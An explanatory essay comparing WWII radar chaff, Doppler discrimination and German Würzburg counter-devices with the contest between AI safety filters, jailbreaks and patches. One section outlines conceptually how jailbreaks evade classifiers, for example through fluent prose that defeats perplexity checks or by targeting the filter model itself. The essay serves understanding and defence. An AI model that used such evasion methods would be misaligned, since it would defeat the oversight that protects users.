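# Chaff, Doppler radar and the repeated patching of AI safety filters

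## How radar, chaff and AI safety filters work

Chaff is a radar countermeasure made of thin reflecting strips or fibres, which an aircraft, ship or missile releases in a cloud to produce false radar echoes. In the Second World War the British called it Window and the Germans called it Düppel. The cloud can hide an aircraft from a radar or draw a missile away from it. Radar designers learned to filter out chaff by its low speed, because the strips lose almost all their speed in the air while the aircraft keeps moving. A later technique, illuminated chaff, gets around this filter. The aircraft transmits a signal at the cloud that makes the echo indicate a false speed.

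AI safety filters have a similar but much shorter history. A safety filter checks the requests that people send to an AI model, or the model's answers, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. People find wordings that get past it, the company running the filter changes it, and people look for new wordings. Whether eighty years of experience with radar helps predict how this contest will go depends on how both technologies work.

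### Pulse, echo and radar cross-section

A pulsed radar sends out a short burst of radio waves and then waits for an echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, *c*, about 300,000 km per second, so the delay τ between pulse and echo gives the distance:

range = *c*τ / 2

The division by two accounts for the pulse travelling to the object and back. An echo that arrives after one millisecond comes from 150 km away. The radar gets the object's direction from where the antenna is pointing. The length of a simple pulse limits how finely the radar can separate objects. A one-microsecond pulse is 300 m long in air, so two objects in the same beam less than 150 m apart in range return overlapping echoes. Chaff strips released close to an aircraft therefore add their echo to the aircraft's own.

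An object's radar cross-section, σ, measures how strongly it reflects radar, in square metres. *Target Radar Cross Section*, a lecture from the US defence research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, defines it as the area that would produce the echo the radar receives if that area intercepted the radar's power and radiated it equally in all directions. The radar cross-section can differ greatly from the object's physical size. The lecture gives 100 m² for a jumbo jet and 100 to 200 m² for a car or small truck, compared with 6 m² for a large fighter and at most 0.01 m² for a bird.

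The signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so the power of the echo falls with the fourth power of range, as Hum shows in *Radar Systems*. Doubling an aircraft's distance cuts the power of its echo to one-sixteenth. A radar measures range, so it can correct for this. But it cannot tell an aircraft from a cloud of foil by echo strength alone if both have a cross-section of 40 m².

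### Why a half-wave strip reflects strongly

When a radio wave passes a metal strip, its electric field drives a current back and forth along the strip, and the current radiates a second wave, which is the echo. The current also reflects at the ends of the strip. If the strip is about half a wavelength long, the reflected current returns in step with the wave's electric field and the current builds up, like the motion of a swing pushed at the right moments.

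For a half-wave strip or wire (a dipole) that lies along the wave's electric field, theory gives a peak radar cross-section of 0.86λ², where λ is the wavelength. Balleri and Butters (2024), in *Measurements and analysis of the radar cross section of chaff dipoles*, tested single copper wires at frequencies from 5 to 11 GHz and found peaks close to the theoretical values. The Federation of American Scientists' *Countermeasures*, a US Navy textbook chapter, gives typical dimensions for a strip meant for a 10 GHz radar as 0.6 inch long and 0.01 inch wide (about 15 mm by 0.25 mm). The face of that strip has an area of about 4 mm², while its peak cross-section by the formula is about 770 mm², some 200 times as much.

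Strips in a cloud point in every direction, which lowers the average. A tilted strip picks up only the part of the electric field that runs along its length, and only part of what it radiates matches the polarisation that the radar receives. The tilt therefore counts twice, and the power of the echo falls roughly with the fourth power of the cosine of the tilt angle. Averaged over all directions that factor is one-fifth, which gives about 0.17λ² per strip. More exact treatments mostly come out a little lower. Peebles (1983), in *Bistatic Radar Cross Sections of Chaff*, cites two early calculations, one of 0.158λ² and one of 0.153λ², while MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Radar Clutter and Chaff* (2002) lists 0.18λ². The usual approximation for *N* randomly oriented half-wave strips is

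σ ≈ 0.15 *N* λ²

The total echo power grows in proportion to the number of strips, *N*, because the strips lie at random distances from the radar. Some echoes reinforce each other and others cancel, so on average their powers add. As the strips move, the total fluctuates around that average.

The number of strips a cloud needs depends heavily on the radar's wavelength. At 53.6 cm, the wavelength of the German Würzburg radar of the Second World War, each strip contributes about 0.043 m² of radar cross-section, and some 2,300 strips match the 100 m² of a jumbo jet. At 3 cm, the same echo takes about 740,000 strips. *Coupled Aerodynamic–Electromagnetic Modeling for RCS Estimation of Million-Scale Chaff Clouds* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern users release fibres by the million. Even so, just 0.1 pound of chaff can equal the echo of a large bomber, according to the Federation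 of American Scientists' chapter.

The formula holds only when the strips are far apart. In *Fast Algorithm for Full-wave EM Scattering Analysis of Large-scale Chaff Cloud*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 randomly placed half-wave strips, with 100 trials for each average spacing. The echo settled at the predicted 0.15*N*λ² for sparse clouds and dropped almost exponentially once the average spacing fell below half a wavelength. Real clouds start out dense. Balleri and Butters estimate that chaff must reflect more than the aircraft within about half a second to break a radar's lock, and at that point few if any strips are the two wavelengths apart that the formula requires. The cloud then reflects roughly like a surface of its own area. Dispensers that use a small explosive charge also eject about half the strips in clumps.

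Chaff's other weakness is its narrow tuning. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a strip responds well only over a band whose width is 10 to 15% of the frequency it is tuned to. It resonates again at multiples of that frequency, but a radar operating between those frequencies gets a much weaker echo. Makers therefore mix strips of several lengths, which widens the coverage but leaves fewer strips for any one wavelength.

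### Doppler shift

An object that moves toward a radar meets the crests of the incoming wave more often than a stationary object would, and it sends each reflected crest back from a little closer in. Both effects raise the frequency of the echo. The change is the Doppler shift:

Doppler shift = 2*v* / λ

Here *v* is the radial speed, the part of the object's motion straight toward or away from the radar. At a wavelength of 53.6 cm, a bomber closing at 100 m/s gives a shift of 2 × 100 / 0.536, or about 373 Hz. Chaff drifting toward the radar on a 10 m/s wind gives about 37 Hz. The radar transmits at about 560 million Hz, so both shifts are less than one part in a million of that frequency. A radar needs a very steady frequency reference to use them.

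Speed is a good test for chaff because of air resistance. A strip has a lot of surface for its weight, so it loses the aircraft's forward speed almost at once and then moves with the wind as it falls. Balleri and Butters give a typical final falling speed of 0.3 m/s, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives 0.5 to 3 m/s. A few thousand strips can cheaply produce an echo as strong as an aircraft's, but they can't match its speed on their own.

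The Doppler test depends on the target's motion. An aircraft flying across the beam has almost no speed toward or away from the radar, so its echo has almost no Doppler shift. Doppler radars also have trouble separating ships from chaff because ships move so slowly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' chapter.

### Filters, jailbreaks and patches

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a safety filter is separate from that training. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists safety training, input guards and output guards as distinct stages of defence. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines the filter as a layer between the model and the user that inspects outputs, and optionally inputs, and blocks or modifies whatever violates a written policy. The filter can consist of fixed rules, or the model can check itself. Often the filter is a classifier, a trained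 model that assigns an input to a category, here harmful or harmless. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its classifiers in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) as smaller AI systems that monitor both users' requests and the model's outputs.

A filter's position affects what it can detect. A filter on the request can stop a harmful exchange before the model runs, but it can check only the user's wording. If someone asks for a scene in a novel in which a chemist explains a procedure, the request may look innocent while the answer contains usable instructions for a poison. A filter on the answer can check the request and the answer together. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) shows that the same guard model can pass a prompt as safe, then correctly flag it once the answer is included. Many systems filter both requests and answers.

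A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should have prevented. If the model has a filter, the jailbreak must also avoid triggering it. Some jailbreaks end in a string of odd characters found by automated search. A filter can detect these by measuring how improbable the text is, but *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that the same test misses jailbreaks in fluent prose. The survey also notes that the filter is usually a language model too, or relies on one, so an attacker can target it together with the model it protects.

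A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic treats universal jailbreaks as the most serious kind.

A patch is a change that a company makes to a filter in response to a known bypass. Typically the company retrains the classifier to recognise the bypass, then deploys the new version. This can inconvenience ordinary users. When Anthropic trained a classifier in June 2026 to block one reported technique, the new version also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

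### The threshold and its two errors

Radars and classifiers both compare a number with a threshold. In a radar, the number is the power of the received signal, which always includes some random noise. O'Donnell (2002), in *Introduction to Radar Systems*, draws it as a jagged line with a level threshold across it. A spike of noise that crosses the threshold is a false alarm, and an aircraft whose echo stays below it is a missed target. A classifier gives each request or answer a score, and the filter blocks anything that scores above the threshold. Blocking a harmless request is a false positive, the counterpart of the radar's false alarm. Some companies let their customers choose the threshold. Google's Vertex AI service, for example, offers five blocking thresholds for each of four categories of harm, according to *Beyond Training*.

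In an invented example, 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests, lets 5 through, and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. Although an error rate of 0.5% sounds low, fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are harmful, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1. The table adds two more invented settings of the same filter.

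| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.05%) | 80 | 20 | about 500 |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.5%) | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 |
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 2%) | 99 | 1 | about 20,000 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 15,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage one missed request can do. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Operators who can tolerate very few false positives need a higher threshold, so they may miss more attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that a classifier may score attacks above harmless text on average and still score many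 of them below that threshold.

Radar operators face the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed targets. The Federation of American Scientists' chapter describes receivers that automatically raise their threshold when jamming would otherwise flood them with false alarms. This keeps the false-alarm rate constant, but the receiver misses weak echoes that the old threshold would have caught, and under severe enough jamming the result is much like switching it off. Moving a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so reducing both requires better information. A radar can measure an echo's speed as well as its strength, and an AI filter can check the model's answer as well as the request.

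### The detecting side and the evading side

The words "attack" and "defence" are confusing in any comparison of these contests. In the Navy chapter, the defence is the air-defence system with its radars, but a pilot who releases chaff against an incoming missile could just as reasonably say that the aircraft is defending itself. In writing about AI, the company is the defender and the user who attempts a jailbreak is the attacker.

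Naming each side by its task keeps the names the same whether that side is attacking or defending. The detecting side, which must tell the real thing from the disguise, is the radar and its designers, or the AI company that runs a filter. The evading side, which tries to pass undetected, is the aircraft or ship that uses chaff, or the user who tries to bypass a filter. An aircraft under missile attack is on the evading side even though it is defending itself, and so is a researcher whom an AI company pays to look for jailbreaks.

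Radar engineers call a step that defeats a radar a countermeasure, and a change to the radar that defeats that step a counter-countermeasure. Chaff was a countermeasure, and Doppler discrimination, which sorts echoes by speed, was the counter-countermeasure. The evading side responded with illuminated chaff. With AI safety filters, a jailbreak corresponds to a countermeasure and a patch to a counter-countermeasure.

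## Hamburg, July 1943: chaff against radars that judged echoes by strength

The Royal Air Force first used chaff, under the codename Window, on the night of 24–25 July 1943, when its Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg. According to the British official history, Webster and Frankland's *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (1961), each crew was ordered to drop one bundle a minute from when it passed 7°30′ east, over the North Sea, until it had passed 7° east on the way home. The bombing began at 12:57 a.m. and lasted about fifty minutes.

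The strips were paper backed with aluminium foil. Jack Furner, a bomber navigator that summer, gives their size as 30 cm by 1.5 cm in a journal of the Royal Air Force Historical Society (2003). Other accounts give 27 cm by 2 cm, which is closer to half the Würzburg radar's 53.6 cm wavelength. Hepcke, in *The Radar War*, puts the night's total at 92 million strips. That figure fits the orders. About 740 bombers reached the city, and the flight in from 7°30′ east and back out took roughly an hour. At one bundle per aircraft per minute, the force dropped about 44,000 bundles, or some 2,000 strips in each.

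The effect was immediate. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly, and the gunners stopped aiming and fired barrages into the general area. British listeners heard a German fighter controller complain, "I cannot follow any hostiles; they are very cunning." The bombs killed about 1,500 people in Hamburg that night, and later raids in the series raised the total to more than 40,000.

### Three bombers lost, or twelve?

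Hepcke, who examined captured Allied radar equipment for a German research institute during the war, writes that the British lost only three aircraft. RAF sources, including Furner and the RAF history chapter *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, give twelve. Webster and Frankland take that number from Bomber Command's report on the raid, which also lists 31 damaged aircraft and attributes five or six losses to night fighters and five or six to anti-aircraft guns.

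Twelve is the more reliable figure because Bomber Command knew which of its crews had not returned, while the Germans could only count wrecks on land. Hepcke also cites no source for the figure of three, and is unreliable on the following raids too. *The Radar War* puts losses on those raids below 3%, but Bomber Command lost 30 of the 777 aircraft it sent to Hamburg on 29 July, or 3.9%.

| Raid | Aircraft sent | Aircraft lost | Loss rate |
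|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, July 1942 | 403 | 29 | 7.2% |
| 43 major raids of the Battle of the Ruhr, March–July 1943 | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24–25 July 1943 (first use of Window) | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Essen, 25–26 July 1943 | 705 | 26 | 3.7% |
| Hamburg, 27–28 July 1943 | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29–30 July 1943 | 777 | 30 | 3.9% |
| Hamburg, 2–3 August 1943 | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |

At the average loss rate of the Ruhr raids, a force of 791 aircraft would have lost about 37. Losses had also been rising. The Government of Canada's *The Bomber War*, an official history of the Canadian squadrons, puts them at 5.4% on the major raids of June 1943.

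Loss rates vary a lot from night to night, so a single raid is weak evidence. The bombers also carried transmitters that jammed the German early-warning radar, which must have helped. But the intercepted radio traffic and the wandering searchlights suggest that the strips protected the heavy bombers, and so do the losses among the Mosquitoes, fast light bombers that flew singly or in small groups. Webster and Frankland note that Window did not protect the Mosquitoes because they did not fly in a mass, and that their casualties rose while those of the heavy bombers fell.

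Most of the advantage was gone in less than a week. Violent thunderstorms caused some of the bomber losses on 2 August, but by then German controllers had stopped trying to guide each fighter to a particular bomber. Although the 200 km cloud of foil hid individual aircraft, it still showed roughly where they all were. The controllers broadcast a running commentary on the position and course of the whole stream, and the pilots searched for targets by eye.

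### Which radars the strips affected

The German defences used three main types of radar. Freya, with a wavelength of about 2.4 m, gave early warning at long range. The Würzburg measured a target's position precisely enough to aim guns and searchlights. A larger version, the Giant Würzburg, let ground controllers steer a night fighter toward a bomber. The fighter's crew used Lichtenstein, a small radar on the aircraft, for the last part of the chase.

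Window worked against the Würzburgs and Lichtenstein but not against Freya. A 30 cm strip is an eighth of Freya's wavelength, far too short to resonate, and a half-wave strip would have been 1.2 m long. Bomber Command jammed Freya with radio noise instead.

Lichtenstein worked in the same frequency range as the Würzburg, so strips of one length would work against the radars used by the guns, the ground controllers and the fighters. The British confirmed the overlap on the night of 3–4 December 1942. According to the Canadian history, a Wellington bomber with a specially trained crew left the main force near Frankfurt and posed as a straggler to attract a night fighter. A Junkers 88 picked it up on radar and attacked repeatedly, wounding four of the crew. The wireless operator transmitted the details of the German signal before the pilot brought the wrecked aircraft down in the English Channel.

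The Würzburg's wavelength also made it easy to deceive. The echo of a half-wave strip grows with the square of the wavelength, so a strip cut for 53.6 cm reflects nearly 29 times as much as one cut for 10 cm. Because German industry had built thousands of Würzburgs for nearly the same wavelength, the British could mass-produce strips of a single length. If the radars had used many different wavelengths, the British would have had to divide each bundle among several lengths.

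The strips fell slowly, so a cloud could also hide the aircraft that followed. At chaff's usual falling speeds, a cloud sinks between 270 m and 2,700 m in fifteen minutes, and for much of that time it stays at or near the bombers' altitude.

### Why echo strength failed

The strip formula gives the size of the false echo. For a bundle of 2,000 strips at the Würzburg's wavelength:

σ ≈ 0.15 × 2,000 × (0.536 m)² ≈ 86 m²

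Furner writes that 2,000 strips looked to a Würzburg operator like one heavy bomber, so 86 m² can also serve as an estimate of the bomber's radar cross-section. Both numbers are rough, partly because an aircraft's echo changes greatly with its angle to the radar.

If a bomber dropped a single bundle of foil, the radar operator had a fair chance of picking out the bomber. A radar sorts echoes by distance into range cells, and with a pulse of two microseconds each cell is 300 m deep. The foil's echo at first merges with the bomber's, but a bomber flying straight away from the radar at 100 m/s leaves the cell within three seconds, while the foil stays behind. The operator then has only two echoes of similar strength to choose between, though choosing the wrong one sends the shells into the foil.

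A stream of bombers made this choice hopeless. The historian Alfred Price, whom Furner cites, calculated that the Hamburg force looked like 11,000 aircraft. With 740 bombers, that is about 14 false echoes for each real one. If each bomber dropped one bundle a minute, each cloud would have lasted about 14 minutes.

By a rough calculation, a radar looking along the bombers' route had on average ten chaff clouds and less than one bomber in each range cell. If 740 bombers pass a point in fifty minutes, about 15 pass every minute. At 100 m/s, these 15 occupy 6 km of the route, which spans 20 range cells. The same 6 km contains about 200 clouds, dropped by these bombers and by the aircraft ahead. A radar beam may cover only part of the stream's width, but this reduces the numbers of clouds and bombers in the same proportion.

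Ten clouds have a combined cross-section of about 860 m². A bomber in the same cell adds 86 m², or 10%. This increase isn't visible because the echo from the foil fluctuates as the strips drift, typically by about as much as its own average.

Raising the detection threshold makes matters worse. If the radar ignores echoes below the equivalent of 50 m², the bombers still appear, but so does every cloud. If the operator raises the threshold to 200 m² to clear the screen, a bomber flying in clean air ahead of the foil disappears, while the cells with ten clouds remain. Most of the foil disappears only when the threshold reaches about 1,000 m² or more, and by then no bomber is visible. Window made the false echoes stronger than the real ones, so no threshold could remove the foil and keep the bombers.

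By the same arithmetic, a few aircraft could imitate a large force. Later in the war the RAF flew decoy raids with 24 aircraft in two lines of twelve, each aircraft dropping a bundle every two seconds. Furner writes that this looked like a formation of about 500 aircraft on a Würzburg.

### The dispute over disclosure

Window was ready more than a year before Hamburg. The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the British armed services, approved its use in April 1942. They withdrew permission after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that the strips would affect the radars in night fighters as well as those that aimed guns.

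Dropping chaff over Germany was risky for Britain because it relied on radar for its own defence. Anyone who found the strips on the ground could measure and copy them, and Britain's radars were at least as vulnerable as Germany's. The British night-fighter sets of 1940 worked at a wavelength of 1.5 m, at which a half-wave strip has a radar cross-section of about 0.34 m², so about 250 such strips would have matched the echo of a whole British bundle.

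Sir Sholto Douglas, the head of Fighter Command, opposed release for this reason. His fighters had to defend British cities at night, and the heavy German raids of 1940–41 were recent. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still had the same worry in July 1943.

Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who had led Britain's early work on air defence, argued in October 1942 that there was no longer a secret to protect. British intelligence had just called it "certain" that the Germans understood the principle. Window was also common gossip in the RAF, and the *Daily Mirror* had printed a cartoon inspired by it. Officials responded by spreading a rumour that the trials had failed.

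Tizard's argument addressed only half of the objection. The Germans understood chaff but were holding it back. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, a catalogue entry for a surviving bundle, explains that they feared giving the RAF an effective tool against German radar. If the British used chaff first, the Germans would lose that reason for restraint, even if their scientists learned nothing from it.

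Bomber Command had the most to gain from Window but did not press for it at first. At a meeting on 4 November 1942 its representative, Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, suggested that sending 300 or more bombers an hour over a target already disrupted the German defences enough. Tizard was absent, and the meeting postponed Window again. Furner recalls Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, as "unwavering" in wanting it, and Harris claims the same in his memoirs. Webster and Frankland, who worked from the minutes, find Harris's apparent indifference at the time hard to explain.

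By the spring of 1943 the balance of risks had changed. In March the Air Staff, the RAF's headquarters staff, estimated that night fighters caused 70% of Bomber Command's losses to enemy action, about half of them under radar control. Guns caused the other 30%, and radar-directed guns caused two-thirds of that. The staff concluded that Window would save at least 35% of the aircraft then being shot down, the share lost to radar-controlled fighters alone. Including radar-directed guns would raise the figure to 55%. Webster and Frankland call the argument optimistic because it assumed that fighters and guns that lost their radar would hit nothing.

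Meanwhile the German bomber force in the west had shrunk. The Air Ministry had estimated that Germany could send 150 to 200 long-range bombers against England in a maximum effort. In June 1943 it halved that estimate and thought Germany could sustain only 10 to 15 a night. Fighter Command also had newer night-fighter radars that worked at a wavelength of about 10 cm, where it would take some 57,000 strips to produce the echo that 2,000 produced on a Würzburg. According to Furner, Fighter Command dropped its objection only when it saw evidence that a revised radar could tell aircraft from foil.

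Practical problems and the wider war delayed Window further. Attendees at a conference on 2 April 1943 learned that the factories were making too little of it, and in the wrong size. An automatic launcher was eighteen months away, so a crew member would have to push the bundles out by hand. The attendees recommended starting to use Window on 1 May, but the Chiefs of Staff postponed it again until after the invasion of Sicily, which began on 10 July.

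Churchill settled the matter at a meeting on 15 July. The Chiefs of Staff now said that using Window since 1 April might have saved 286 bombers and their crews, a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength. Morrison wanted to take the question to the War Cabinet. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, replied that the German bomber force was "weak, badly trained and fully extended". Churchill said that the question was too technical for the Cabinet, accepted personal responsibility, and allowed Bomber Command to use Window from 23 July.

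The figure of 286 is somewhat suspect. Bomber Command lost 858 aircraft between 1 April and 14 July, and 286 is exactly a third of that. Portal had separately estimated a saving of 230 from a count of 682 losses, again about a third. Both estimates assume the same saving on every raid over three and a half months, as if the Germans would not adapt. The first raid cut losses by much more than a third, and later raids cut them by less. From 24 July to 18 November 1943 Bomber Command lost 4.1% of the aircraft it sent on major raids against Germany, compared with 4.7% in the Battle of the Ruhr, a drop of about one-eighth. Webster and Frankland think that losses would have risen without Window, so the true saving was probably larger than one-eighth, though it is unlikely to have stayed at a third for months.

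Part of the delay is defensible. Chaff would work best on its first few nights, so the surprise was worth more to a force of 791 bombers than to the 400 or so that Bomber Command could send to Hamburg in July 1942. Waiting also gave Britain time to fit less vulnerable radars. The delay is much harder to defend for the spring of 1943, when the German bomber force was already small and Bomber Command was losing hundreds of crews. Webster and Frankland describe the sixteen-month delay as a last successful bluff by the German bombers.

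The retaliation that Douglas and Morrison had feared came in October 1943, when German bombers began dropping their own strips, about 80 cm long, over England. The bombers were too few to gain much from this, and British night fighters often found them anyway.

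## The Würzburg radar, 1943–45: tests of pulse shape, propeller modulation and Doppler shift

German engineers were discussing how to protect their radars from chaff at least eighteen months before the British dropped it on Hamburg. The Centre for German Communication and related Technology, a Dutch foundation that studies German wartime electronics, has a page called *Düppel considerations* that summarises a chronology written in about December 1943. A conference of professors discussed the threat on 19 January 1942. In another entry, dated 22 August 1941, an engineer named Hoffmann-Heyden points out that foil could jam radar. That entry appears between ones for January and October 1942, so the year may be a mistake.

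On 29 October 1942 a section of the German air ministry called for immediate action against chaff. Six weeks later Dr Plendl, who headed German high-frequency research, received orders to start developing a remedy. On 6 January 1943 the radar test station at Werneuchen, near Berlin, reported on chaff and proposed investigating a Doppler technique by Professor H. G. Müller. The Germans therefore had the right idea more than six months before the Hamburg raid, but they had no device in service when it came. Secrecy probably slowed them, because the authorities had severely restricted mention of chaff.

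On 10 August 1943, little more than two weeks after the first chaff raid, engineers at Werneuchen demonstrated an early version of Würzlaus, a Doppler device. On 11 September they showed an improved version together with Nürnberg, which detected propellers. Hepcke dates the first deliveries of Würzlaus to mid-September. Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, has both devices in large-scale use by November, three to four months after the raid. Some later accounts say that every Würzburg received Würzlaus in July and August, but that can't be right if its designers were still demonstrating it in September.

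Modifying the Würzburg made more sense than replacing it, because Germany had about 4,000 sets in service by 1945, each with ten trained operators. *Electronics Warfare* (1945), the public account of radar countermeasures by the US government's Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, puts the investment at roughly one billion dollars.

### Taunus and Nürnberg: the edge of the echo and the beat of the propellers

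Two of the add-ons were amplitude tests, which use an echo's strength, shape over time or flicker, without measuring speed. Taunus tested how steeply the echo rose. An aircraft is small compared with the 600 m length of a Würzburg pulse, so its echo rises almost as abruptly as the pulse itself. The echo from a cloud of foil that has spread over several hundred metres builds up gradually as the pulse travels into it.

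When the operator moved the Taunus switch, a circuit differentiated the signal, so the height of the trace showed how fast the echo was changing rather than how strong it was. If two echoes reach the same strength, one in 0.2 microseconds and the other in 2, the first is ten times as tall as the second after differentiation. The test was weak against a bundle of chaff that had only just opened, because such a bundle is about as compact as an aircraft and its echo rises about as steeply.

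Nürnberg let the operator listen to the echo. According to the Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *TME 11-219*, which annotates an Allied handbook on German radar, the operator who measured fine range kept the target's echo on a marker at the centre of the screen. The pulse that produced the marker also switched on an amplifier briefly, as that echo arrived, and the amplifier fed headphones. A small Würzburg sent 3,750 pulses a second and a Giant Würzburg 1,875. Both rates are audible, so any echo on the marker produced a steady high tone.

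An aircraft's turning propellers make its echo grow and shrink slightly, which adds a flutter to the tone. A three-bladed propeller turning 20 times a second, for example, gives a flutter of 60 Hz. Foil strips tumble, but each at its own rate, so a cloud of them gives no regular flutter. Unlike a Doppler test, Nürnberg still worked when an aircraft flew across the beam, because the propellers kept turning. But the operator could listen to only one echo at a time, and had to choose which one to put on the marker.

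Laboratory research on both problems continued. *Investigation into the fundamental possibilities of protecting ground radar installations*, an entry in the historical database of the German Research Foundation (DFG), records a 1943 contract for protecting the Würzburg and two other radars against foil. Another entry, *Fundamental investigation of propeller modulation*, records a second contract from the same year.

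### Würzlaus: Doppler shift on the screen

An ordinary Würzburg could not measure Doppler shift because its transmitter started each pulse at a random phase, or point in the wave's cycle, which made the echo's phase random too. Würzlaus added a small, steady oscillator that forced the transmitter to start every pulse at the same phase, making the radar coherent.

With that reference, the deflection on the screen depends on whether the echo arrives in step with the oscillator. A bomber closing at 100 m/s moves 2.7 cm between pulses. This shortens the path out and back by 5.3 cm, a tenth of the wavelength, and so shifts the phase of the echo by about 36 degrees. The deflection runs through a full cycle every ten pulses, or 373 times a second, which is the bomber's Doppler shift. The eye cannot follow changes this fast, so the successive traces blur together.

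Foil drifts slowly, so its deflection hardly changes from one pulse to the next. Hepcke describes the chaff echo as slightly wavy and the aircraft's as a washed-out louse, which probably explains the name Würzlaus, since *Laus* is German for louse. The foil echoes stayed on the screen, and the operator sorted the wavy echoes from the blurred ones by eye.

The table gives the shifts for a small Würzburg, calculated for a wavelength of 53.6 cm and 3,750 pulses a second.

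| Object | Speed toward the radar | Doppler shift | Phase change between pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil in a 10 m/s wind | 10 m/s | 37 Hz | 4° |
| Foil in a 30 m/s wind | 30 m/s | 112 Hz | 11° |
| Bomber at 100 m/s, 60° off the line to the radar | 50 m/s | 187 Hz | 18° |
| Bomber at 100 m/s, straight in | 100 m/s | 373 Hz | 36° |
| Bomber at 100 m/s, straight across the beam | 0 m/s | 0 Hz | 0° |

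Some accounts of the Laus devices mention a filter that passed only shifts between 200 and 700 Hz. Solving the Doppler formula for speed gives the range of targets it would accept:

speed = shift × λ / 2

200 Hz × 0.268 m ≈ 54 m/s

700 Hz × 0.268 m ≈ 188 m/s

This range suits the bombers of the time and excludes foil in all but the strongest winds. It also excludes any bomber flying at 100 m/s on a course more than about 57 degrees off the line to the radar, because less than 54 m/s of its speed is toward or away from the set. Accounts differ on whether the filter belonged to Würzlaus or to a later device, K-Laus. K-Laus is more likely, because it separated aircraft from foil electrically and would have had a use for a filter, while Würzlaus left that task to the operator's eye.

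### K-Laus and Windlaus: automatic cancellation

Telefunken, which designed the Würzburg, developed K-Laus to remove foil echoes from the screen. The device sent the signal through two identical channels, delayed one and subtracted it from the other. An echo that had not changed during the delay cancelled out, while an echo from a moving aircraft left a remainder.

Hepcke gives the delay as 2 microseconds, but this is almost certainly wrong. In that time a bomber moves 0.2 mm and the phase of its echo shifts by about a quarter of a degree, so subtraction would cancel the bomber's echo along with the foil's. Two microseconds is the length of one pulse, and subtracting a copy delayed by that much compares neighbouring parts of the same echo. This tests the echo's shape, much as Taunus did. To detect movement, the device had to compare the echoes of successive pulses, which on a small Würzburg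 were 1/3,750 of a second apart, or about 267 microseconds.

Wind kept this method from cancelling foil echoes completely. In a 30 m/s wind blowing toward the radar, the phase of the foil's echo shifts by 11 degrees between pulses. Windlaus compensated for the wind's speed, so that drifting foil behaved as if it were stationary. The correction cannot have been fixed, because the foil's speed toward the radar depends on the direction the radar is pointing, and wind also changes with altitude.

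Few if any operators used K-Laus in combat. Hepcke writes that engineers tested it in the summer of 1944 and seems to say that it did not enter service before the war ended, but the English translation is ambiguous. Other accounts say that by January 1945 the Luftwaffe, the German air force, had ordered 1,000 sets of the device with the filter and had 40 or 50 in use. Even 50 sets would have equipped only about one Würzburg in a hundred.

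### Three tests on one panel

Werneuchen proposed the Doppler method before Hamburg, and Würzlaus was the first device engineers demonstrated afterwards. Nürnberg, an amplitude test, appeared a month later, in September, alongside the improved Würzlaus. These dates don't support the idea that the Germans turned to Doppler only after more refined amplitude tests had failed. The list of dates also mentions listening for Doppler shift at that September demonstration, so the headphones may have served both tests.

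The devices did not replace one another. *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, from the Centre for German Communication and related Technology, reprints articles from a restricted American wartime radar magazine. It includes a photograph of a small Würzburg's anti-jamming panel, marked NWT for Nürnberg, Würzlaus and Taunus, which put all three tests within the operator's reach.

Keeping all three tests was sensible because each failed under different conditions. If a bomber crossed the beam, Würzlaus showed no blur, but Nürnberg could still detect the propellers. If foil had just left an aircraft, its sharp edge could pass the Taunus test, but the other two could still identify it because it had already lost most of its speed and had no propellers. However, someone had to choose the right test, often while several formations approached and gun crews waited for data.

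### Range, skill and three times the foil

According to the American magazine, all three devices reduced the Würzburg's range, and Allied analysts at first thought the loss was serious enough to make the devices ineffective. The magazine gives no figure for the loss. A small Würzburg had a practical range of about 30 km, and the gun-aiming calculator accepted ranges up to 19.9 km. A bomber flying at 100 m/s would cover the 10 km between them in 100 seconds, which was the time the crew had to find the target and start tracking it smoothly. An add-on that cut the range by a third would have removed all of that time.

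Results also depended heavily on the operators. The crew of a Würzburg steered it by comparing the heights of echoes on small screens. The Würzlaus picture interfered with that comparison, so engineers had to rearrange the display, which made it harder to read. Even the unmodified set had a confusing picture. According to a British technical note of June 1944, quoted in Bauer's *Deckname Würzburg*, the rotating antenna element made each echo vary between zero and its maximum, so that it appeared as a solid patch of light. An operator using Würzlaus would have had to tell this flicker from the blur of a moving aircraft.

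The best available measure of the benefit is Hepcke's statement that bombers had to drop three times as much foil to blind a Würzburg with Würzlaus as one without it. Hepcke does not explain how this was measured, but is more reliable on engineering than on Allied losses. Price broadly agrees, writing that Würzlaus and Nürnberg let operators track aircraft through small quantities of chaff but that large quantities swamped both.

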